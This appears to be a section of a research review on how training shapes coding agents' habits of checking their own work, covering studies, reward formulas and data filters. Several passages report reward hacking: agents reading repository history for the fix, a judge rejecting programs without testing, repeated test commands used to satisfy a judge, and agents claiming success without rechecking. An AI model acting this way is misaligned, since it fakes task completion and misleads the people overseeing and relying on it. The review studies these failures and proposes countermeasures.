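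Whether training encourages or discourages checking depends only on the difference in pass rates between attempts with checks and attempts without them. If checked attempts pass less often, training discourages checking, even if some of the checks found real errors.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning assigns credit to whole attempts, so a pointless check in a passing attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. This averages out over many groups of attempts if the check appears in passing attempts only by chance, but not if it is consistently associated with passing. For example, if an agent tends to run a final test when the bug was easy to find, the test gets credit for passes that happened because the bug was easy.

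The model learns nothing about whether to check from some groups. If all eight attempts contain a check, *m* and the sum are both zero, although training can still favour one kind of check over another. The terminal agents described earlier checked nearly every first solution, so they would be close to this case. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. The share of such groups rose from 44.7% to 51.4% during one of Du and colleagues' training runs, mainly because the model began to succeed on every attempt at more tasks.

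### How much a check can earn

In training, the benefit of a check is a higher chance of passing the grader. Let *a* be the share of first solutions that are right, and let *d* and *r* again be the chances that a check detects an error and that the agent then repairs it. Checking adds:

(1 − a) · d · r

With the terminal agents' average rates (*d* = 0.61 and *r* = 0.49), the gain shrinks quickly as first solutions improve. The last column subtracts a hypothetical length penalty of 0.02 reward for the extra steps.

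| Share of first solutions that are right (a) | Gain from checking | Gain after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 27 points | 25 points |
| 0.40 | 18 points | 16 points |
| 0.70 | 9 points | 7 points |
| 0.95 | 1.5 points | −0.5 points |

With the penalty, checking lowers the average reward once *a* is above about 93%. The same training setup could therefore strengthen the habit while the model is weak and erode it later. Even without a penalty, a gain of 1.5 points is hard to reinforce. If each attempt has a 95% chance of passing, all eight attempts pass in about two-thirds of groups, and those groups produce no update.

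A limit on steps can act like a penalty on extra steps if attempts that reach it count as failures. At *a* = 0.95, checking stops being worthwhile if its extra steps push more than about 1.5% of attempts over the limit. At *a* = 0.4, the threshold is 31%.

This model leaves out a good deal:

- An agent may respond to a false alarm by breaking work that was right.
- Agents also test before they have a complete solution, and they sometimes fix errors that their first check missed.
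- *d* and *r* vary between models and can change during training.
- The grader has to notice the error too. If it doesn't test for a fault that the agent found and repaired, the repair earns nothing.
- An agent may find an easier way to pass. Before Du and colleagues added defences, they found agents reading the repository's history, which could reveal the fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%.

### Training runs in which checking grew

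The first reports that the habit had grown came from developers describing their own models. In 2025, the Agentica team and Together AI trained DeepSWE-Preview by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-32B. (The model is separate from the DeepSWE benchmark.) They reported that it had learned to think about edge cases and run regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Later that year, Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced its model Composer and wrote that it had learned to write and run unit tests during reinforcement learning without specific instruction. Neither report included a measurement of how much the behaviour changed.

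Du and colleagues did measure it. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 programming tasks, separately in three harnesses. For the run in the OpenHands harness, software scanned 420 trajectories from the start of training and 420 from the end:

| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reads back a file it edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
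| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

In this harness, the model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. The model also ran the test suite more often in the Claude Code harness. It barely improved at recovering from failed commands, and Du and colleagues conclude that training changed self-checking more than error recovery.

Some of the growth in read-backs may come from longer runs. The average attempt grew from 46.6 to 83.1 turns, which gives an agent many more chances to reopen a file it has edited. The scan also doesn't distinguish rereading a file to check an edit from rereading it to prepare the next one. As runs grew longer, the share of validation attempts that used up their budget on repeated, unproductive steps also rose, from 1.6% to 5.4%.

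Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, used a measure closer to a final check. They counted how many distinct verification commands, such as project tests, short scripts or runs of the program itself, an agent ran after its last edit to the code. They trained MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 tasks that software agents had built by removing working features from open-source projects. The average rose from 2.03 commands early in training to 2.53 late in training.

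The change varied on benchmarks outside the training set:

| Benchmark | Distinct checks after the last edit | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing issues) | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (writing whole programs) | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

On ProgramBench, the number of final checks stayed the same or rose slightly while attempts became about a fifth shorter. Longer attempts therefore cannot explain every result, although the clearest increases in checking came with more turns.

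Ye and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model, which is the comparison the credit argument depends on. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own check passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the others (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). Under outcome-based reinforcement learning, a difference in this direction would make such checks more common. However, the checks may not have caused the difference, because an agent may be more likely to write one when the work is already going well.

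The 4.2-point difference is also much smaller than the 18 points in the simple model, even though the agent passed only 35% to 45% of these tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because attempts without an agent-written check may still have run the project's existing tests. For the same reason, the 4.2 points don't measure the value of checking as a whole.

### Training runs in which checking declined

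Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, found the opposite trend. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for two epochs, or passes through a set of 1,058 programming tasks, and rewarded only patches that passed the task's tests. They compared the average number of test executions per attempt during the first ten updates of each epoch:

| Training run | First epoch | Second epoch | Change |
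|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| Basic harness, with hints about how to approach the repair | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
| The same kind of hints, and a harness that gained a testing tool and reminders | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

The agents tested less but did not become worse at solving issues. In the first run, the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.2% before training to 47.8% afterwards. Some of the tests they dropped may have been repeated runs on half-finished code that a better agent no longer needs. Tang and colleagues say their figures do not establish the cause.

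The full method, HarnessAdapt-RL, changes the harness while training continues. A second model reads recent trajectories and proposes new tools and hooks. After reading trajectories in which agents skipped tests, it rewrote the tool that prepares a patch for submission. The tool now looks for existing tests related to the changed code and runs up to two test files or modules within 25 seconds. A hook reports any failures with a suggestion to inspect them, but the agent can still submit.

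The agent then made 184 attempts at the same 46 tasks with each version of the harness. The pass rate was 6.3% higher, in relative terms, with the new version. A later proposal added an instruction for the agent to run another test itself whenever the automatic selection produced no evidence. The pass rate fell by 2.3% with that version, so the training software rejected it. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the first proposal also changed a review reminder, which may have contributed to its result.

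The trained model came to depend on its harness. It solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the final tools and hooks, but 52.8% with the basic harness. That gap reflects all the additions together, including tools for reading, editing and restoring files, so it doesn't measure the effect of the automatic tests alone.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a report on the OpenThoughts-Agent project, shows another decline. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with the same method in two runs, one on programming puzzles that each require a single Python function and the other on an LLM-verified set of freelance jobs.

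| Change per attempt | Programming puzzles | Freelance jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction phrases | 0.63 → 1.14 (+81%) | 19.7 → 8.0 (−59%) |
| Tool calls | +31% | −8% |
| Turns | +32% | −11% |

A 59% fall in self-correction phrases is weak evidence that the agent checked its work less, because an agent can run a test without commenting on it. It can also write "that looks wrong, let me fix it" without running anything. Near the end of the puzzle run, self-correction phrases rose sharply while tool calls fell. About 80% of attempts timed out, and the average reward dropped from a peak of about 0.51 to about 0.13. The figures in the table come from a version saved before this collapse.

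The two columns probably also come from different test tasks, since both runs started from the same model but the starting figures are 0.63 and 19.7 phrases per attempt. In the freelance run, a model that compared attempts from before and after training described the earlier agent as stuck in loops of malformed tool calls, so some of the self-correction that disappeared may have been wasted effort.

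### Comparing the runs

All of these runs used a pass-or-fail reward with no explicit charge for length or tool calls, so a length penalty cannot explain the declines. The runs differ in most other respects:

| Model and harness or tasks | Limit on each training attempt | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenHands | 200,000 tokens | Share of attempts that reread an edited file | 73.6% → 98.1% |
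| MiMo-V2.5 | 500 turns | Distinct checks after the last edit | +25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B in mini-swe-agent | 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens | All test executions | −45% |
| 8B model in Terminus-2, puzzles | 30 minutes and about 33,000 tokens | Self-correction phrases | +81% |
| The same model in Terminus-2, freelance jobs | 30 minutes and about 33,000 tokens | Self-correction phrases | −59% |

The difference between the measures could by itself produce opposite results from the same change in behaviour. Suppose an agent early in training makes four edits, runs the tests after each of the first three, and submits without testing the fourth. Later in training, it makes one edit, tests it and submits. Tang and colleagues' measure would record a fall in test executions from three to one, while Ye and colleagues' measure would record a rise in checks after the last edit from zero to one.

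The experiments test a few explanations. A lack of tools or reminders can't fully explain the drop in test executions, because the drop was largest in the run that had both. It also occurred with and without hints. Raoof and colleagues varied only the training tasks and got opposite changes in how long and how actively the agent worked. This suggests that the tasks matter, but the evidence is weaker because they didn't measure both agents on the same test tasks. The harness also affects the length of attempts. With the same model and tasks, Du and colleagues saw average responses grow from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens in OpenHands, but only from about 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code.

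The step limit is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it. Agents in Tang and colleagues' basic-harness run used an average of 52 of their 60 turns, so running a test often left fewer turns for editing, while MiMo-V2.5 had up to 500 turns. But Tang and colleagues' training ignored attempts that the limit cut off, so it did not directly penalize checks that made an agent run out of turns. Du and colleagues kept the grader's verdict for attempts that reached a turn or token limit, and Raoof and colleagues gave timeouts a reward of zero, which penalizes slow checks more directly. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train one model on the same tasks with several limits and count its checks.

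Another conjecture, that checking declines because the model improves and has less to gain from it, fits the simple model but not the run with the basic harness. In that run, all eight attempts failed in about half of the groups and all eight passed in only 8%. First solutions were often wrong, so a useful check could still have found many errors. The small model may instead have been unable to fix the errors its tests exposed, in which case *r* would be low and the tests would bring little gain. The terminal study gives some support to this, because Qwen3.5-9B's checks there exposed about 70% of its wrong solutions, though on different tasks. Tang and colleagues did not measure repair rates.

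The effect of model size is also hard to isolate, because the models differ in their earlier training too. Dividing by the standard deviation is unlikely to be the cause, because Ye and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both left it out and got opposite results, and because within a group it changes the size of the credit but not its sign. The researchers also trained each of these configurations only once, or analysed the behaviour of only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

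### Penalties on tool calls

Developers who want shorter runs can subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent calls a tool. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform penalty also suppresses useful calls on hard questions. They instead penalize extra calls more when the question is easy for the model.

For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and the software blocks tools in at least two of them to find out whether the model can manage without. Let D be the share of attempts that fail, *c* the number of tool calls in an attempt, and c_min the smallest number in any correct attempt. The reward R becomes:

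R′ = [D + (1 − D) · e^(−β(c − c_min))] · R

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct attempt makes enough extra calls to bring the exponential term down to 0.5. If 14 of the 16 attempts are correct, D is 0.125 and the attempt keeps 56% of its reward. If only two are correct, D is 0.875 and it keeps 94%.

Compared with ordinary group-relative training, this method reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% on three small models, while average scores rose by a relative 7% to 10%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction came from questions that required searching, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On mathematics problems, calls rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The method also changes how much individual words count in training, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement in scores.

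These agents answered questions with a search engine or a Python interpreter and had no files or records to change, so the results do not show how such a penalty affects read-backs. The formula would count a read-back as one more call and penalize it most on tasks the model usually gets right. Checking is expected to improve the chance of passing the grader least on those tasks, but errors on them may not be the least harmful. An agent that sends payments correctly 95% of the time would lose reward for confirming each one, although the reward does not reflect how much a wrong payment costs.

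## Training agents to check better

Rewarding outcomes strengthens checking only if checking raises the pass rate, and in some training runs agents checked less as training went on. Developers can also train checking directly, by showing the model good checks, rewarding the tests it writes, ranking its attempts, or penalizing steps such as submitting untested work. Whichever method they use, they need a way to tell useful checks from those that only look useful.

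### Learning from a teacher's checks

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher usually carries out the whole task, so the student sees it check the teacher's own solutions. In use, the student has to check its own solutions, which contain different mistakes. Luo and colleagues, who had found that terminal agents miss many of their errors, designed Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD) to address this:

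1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same history and the same files. Temporary instructions tell it to check the solution, repair any defect and check again.
3. The official grader tests the result, and the researchers keep only the runs that pass.
4. They delete the temporary instructions and train the student to reproduce the teacher's part. The student's own part remains as context, but the student does not learn to repeat it.

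If the student's solution is already correct, the run shows how to confirm that and stop. Under the temporary instructions, a result counts as evidence only if it comes from checking the actual final work after the last relevant change. The expected value must not come from the program under test, and the teacher should not repeat checks just to show that it has checked.

The researchers compared SCVD with ordinary full-trajectory distillation on the same tasks, using about 7,500 examples per student. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

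| Student | TerminalBench2.1: untrained | Full distillation | SCVD | SWE-bench Verified: untrained | Full distillation | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59 | 27.72 | 36.33 | 62.00 | 36.13 | 59.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44 | 55.06 | 63.30 | 70.53 | 64.13 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20 | 45.32 | 49.81 | 65.73 | 53.47 | 70.00 |

On TerminalBench2.1, models trained with SCVD scored 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points higher than the untrained models and 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than models trained with full distillation. The training data was all terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified tested whether the students kept their other skills. Full distillation lowered all three models' scores on it, while SCVD lowered only the smallest model's, by 2.2 points.

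SCVD changes both whose solution the teacher checks and which part of the run the student learns. To isolate the first change, the researchers trained the 9B student only on the teacher's checks and repairs, but varied who had produced the solutions being checked. After training, the student solved 33.33% of tasks when those solutions were its own and 29.21% when they were the teacher's.

After SCVD, the student models also wrote better first solutions, although they had learned only from what came after the first solution. Across the three models, first-solution accuracy rose by 5.50 points on average, and the net gain from later work rose by 7.24 points. The 7.24-point rise could come from detecting more errors, repairing more of them, or both.

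On tasks that all three versions of a model could solve, SCVD reduced the number of turns by 12.0% to 35.6%, but the students generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. Total tokens still fell because the students processed their growing context fewer times. But if a generated token costs five times as much as an input token, the published counts imply that the total price would barely change for the 27B model and would rise by about 4% and 24% for the other two.

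### Rewarding the tests an agent writes

Reinforcement learning can reward the check itself as well as the finished work. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ReVeal*, trained models to alternate between writing a program and writing tests for it. Software ran the tests and returned the results, and the model revised its program. The final program earned a reward for the share of official tests it passed, and each turn also earned its own reward:

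- **Programming turns:** The first program earned its pass rate on the official tests. Each later program earned the change in pass rate since the previous one.
- **Testing turns:** The model earned the share of its new tests that a known correct solution passed. It also shared the credit for the next program.

The per-turn reward for tests did not count toward the program written before them. Otherwise, the model could have written trivial programs that were easy to test correctly, just to earn that reward.

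The researchers evaluated the models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. These results are for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 26.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with one attempt and no tools | 33.9% |
| Alternating programs and tests, rewarding only the outcome | 37.5% |
| Alternating programs and tests, also rewarding each turn | 38.0% |

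Rewarding each turn added only half a point. Most of the gain over single-attempt training came when the model could run tests and revise, which also gave it more computation per problem. With a stronger starting model, the first program was right 36.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% after single-attempt training, but accuracy reached 42.4% when the model could continue for up to 19 turns.

During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, but a correct test can still be a weak check. For a sorting program, a test with a single number gets the same reward as one with duplicates and negative numbers. The reward for tests discourages false alarms but does not directly penalize missed errors. The shared credit for the next program only indirectly favours tests that lead to improvements. Mohsin and colleagues addressed this problem by also rewarding tests for rejecting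 wrong repairs.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) takes a similar approach to training a model that judges programs. In a diagnostic run, the model was rewarded only for correct verdicts. Because 85% of the training programs had failed the official tests, it could score well by rejecting programs without testing them. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The revised method gives little reward for a correct rejection unless the model also supplies a counterexample that software can run and confirm.

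### Comparing an agent's own attempts

If every attempt at a task fails, an outcome reward gives the same score to an agent that found the faulty file and one that never looked for it. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model being trained rank such attempts, a method they call Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR).

After the tests have graded a group of attempts, the model compares pairs of attempts that had the same result. It sees the commands and their output, but not the agent's private reasoning. It also sees the reference fix, which it did not have while working. It chooses the better attempt and labels its preference slight, clear or strong. Software combines these choices into a ranking and raises or lowers each failed attempt's score by at most 0.15. A pass still earns 1, so a failed attempt cannot score higher than a pass, however convincing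 its debugging is.

On SWE-bench Verified, BSR raised the average score of Qwen3-14B from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 training steps, and that of Qwen3-32B from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270 steps. Random bonuses of the same size did not help, so the gains seem to depend on the rankings. The published margins of error come from repeated evaluations of the trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

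BSR hardly changed how often the agents checked their work. The rate of testing after an edit rose from 0.301 to 0.311. This is not surprising, because the main version ranked only failed attempts and judged them mostly by their progress toward a fix. The instruction to consider whether the agent had verified its result applied to successful attempts, which Wu and colleagues left unranked because ranking them too took more comparisons without improving the scores.

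The 0.15 limit also does not always keep the judge's influence small. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, two receive +0.15, two receive −0.15 and the rest receive nothing. If the training software divides by the standard deviation, as in the earlier formula, the top two each have an advantage of about 1.41, compared with 1.29 for each passing attempt in the earlier example with three passes out of eight. A mistaken ranking could therefore matter most on tasks the agent never solves.

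### Penalizing a bad step

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, argue that software can often recognize a bad action more reliably than it can measure progress. Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a set of rules that software applies to every action. An action receives a penalty if it breaks a rule and a credit if it meets an outstanding requirement. The training software applies these penalties and credits only to the words that produced the action, not to the rest of the attempt.

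One experiment trained Qwen3-4B on command-line tasks with a penalty for destructive commands. The resulting agents averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on the outcome alone. Their success rates, 9.7% and 12.2% respectively, were too close to distinguish.

A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. In a theorem-proving experiment, a model that received only penalties for failed steps avoided the penalties by not attempting proofs, and its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three training runs. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalizing actions rather than a lack of progress, keeping the outcome reward, and giving credit for the desired alternative. This credit can reinforce the alternative only if the agent sometimes tries it.

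They demonstrate the last point with a file-writing tool that reports success but changes nothing unless the agent has first read an access file and requested permission. The untrained model never read the file, and every training method that relied only on rewards ended with no successes. When a single demonstration was added, the trained agent succeeded on every new task of the same kind.

Some of their rules already concern checking. In a set of file tasks, the agent lost reward for submitting an untested change. Another experiment rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for running tests while it tried to repair real software, and penalised it for editing without testing. This raised test runs to between 7.6 and 12.9 per attempt and made untested edits rare, but the model was weak and still solved almost no tasks.

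A developer could treat "claimed success without a read-back" as a similar violation. For an agent that changes customer records, the rules might be:

- Each write adds the record to a list of unconfirmed changes.
- The first successful read of that record after the write removes it from the list and earns a small credit.
- A claim of success while the list still has entries incurs a penalty.
- A report that the outcome is unknown incurs no penalty.

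Penalizing an agent for claiming success without checking fits the advice to penalize an action, because the penalty applies to the claim rather than to the missing check. Software can easily detect the claim if the agent ends each run by calling a tool that has a field for success, as in CodeActionBench. The penalty would rarely affect the terminal agents described earlier, which almost always checked, but it could affect the robot agents that declared success without looking again.

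Nobody has tested these exact rules, and an agent could exploit them. It might report every outcome as unknown, so the outcome reward would have to favour a definite answer when a read could have provided one. It might write the same record repeatedly to collect more credit, which the developer could prevent by giving credit only once per record. The hardest problem is that the rule would also reward an agent that reads a record without comparing it with the request.

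### Checks performed to satisfy a judge

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides each attempt into stages, such as reproducing a bug and verifying a fix. Each stage has a postcondition, and the agent receives extra reward for stages that meet it. Software tests some postconditions directly, while a language model judges the others. The paper reports that this can lead to ritual checking. If a postcondition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything.

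The researchers added rules that can only lower the reward. The rules penalize:

- running the same command a third time in a row
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands or scripts that only print fixed text
- turns before the last one in which the agent takes no action

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without these rules. With them, it solved 56.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and almost never repeated commands in the penalized ways. Without them, it solved 49.4%, repeated commands 66.8% more than the untrained model did, and made 18.7% more tool calls than the version trained with the rules. Counting tool calls alone could therefore have made the worse agent look more careful.

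The same rules could punish useful checks in other settings. An agent waiting for a deployment has to read the status repeatedly, and an agent reading from a replica may need to wait and try again, though neither changes anything between reads. Exempting pending operations or having the harness do the polling would avoid the penalty. The rules can also miss empty checks if the agent varies the command. For example, an agent could run a program on a new input each time without ever comparing the output with the right answer.

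Replacing the rules with a model's judgment does not necessarily help. In a customer-service simulation, Li and Shi penalized violations identified by either a fixed rule or the model they were training. Attempts averaged 0.38 violations with the rule, though its results varied widely across three runs, and 0.94 with the model as judge. The model caught every violation but also raised some false alarms, which Li and Shi blame for the poor result.

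*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, because training widens the gap between what the reward measures and what the developer wants. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the agent's checks find errors, for example by planting new faults for it to find.

### Filtering out repeated checks

Developers who train agents on recorded runs also decide which checks the training data includes. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained small web agents on runs by a system built on GPT-5.4. They kept a run only if it passed three separate reviews of its correctness, its efficiency, and whether the agent had consulted the user when necessary before an irreversible step.

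A language model rates each run's efficiency from 1 to 5, looking for loops and unnecessary actions. The researchers keep runs rated 4 or higher. They count "repeated state-checks", redundant clicks and unnecessary navigation as faults because a student model that copied them would be correct but slow.

The resulting 9B model completed 63.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses popular websites, compared with 34.1% for the earlier Fara-7B. The new model also had a stronger teacher, a different base model and new practice websites, so this gain does not show what the efficiency filter contributed.

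Such a filter can remove useful checks along with wasteful ones. Because every run in the training data is correct, a final read-back usually confirms that nothing is wrong and can look unnecessary in hindsight. When a check does expose an error, the run also contains the mistake and its repair, which may lower its efficiency rating further.

A modest, unintended bias in the judge would change what the student learns. In an invented example, half of 1,000 correct runs end with a read-back. If the judge rejects 30% of those runs and 10% of the others, 350 runs with a read-back and 450 without remain. The share with a read-back falls from 50% to about 44%.

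A safer filter would allow the first read of a record after each change. It would count a later read as redundant only if the earlier result had been clear, no effect was pending and nothing had changed since. Before training begins, developers could also check for a loss like this one by comparing the share of runs that read back their last change in the unfiltered and filtered data.
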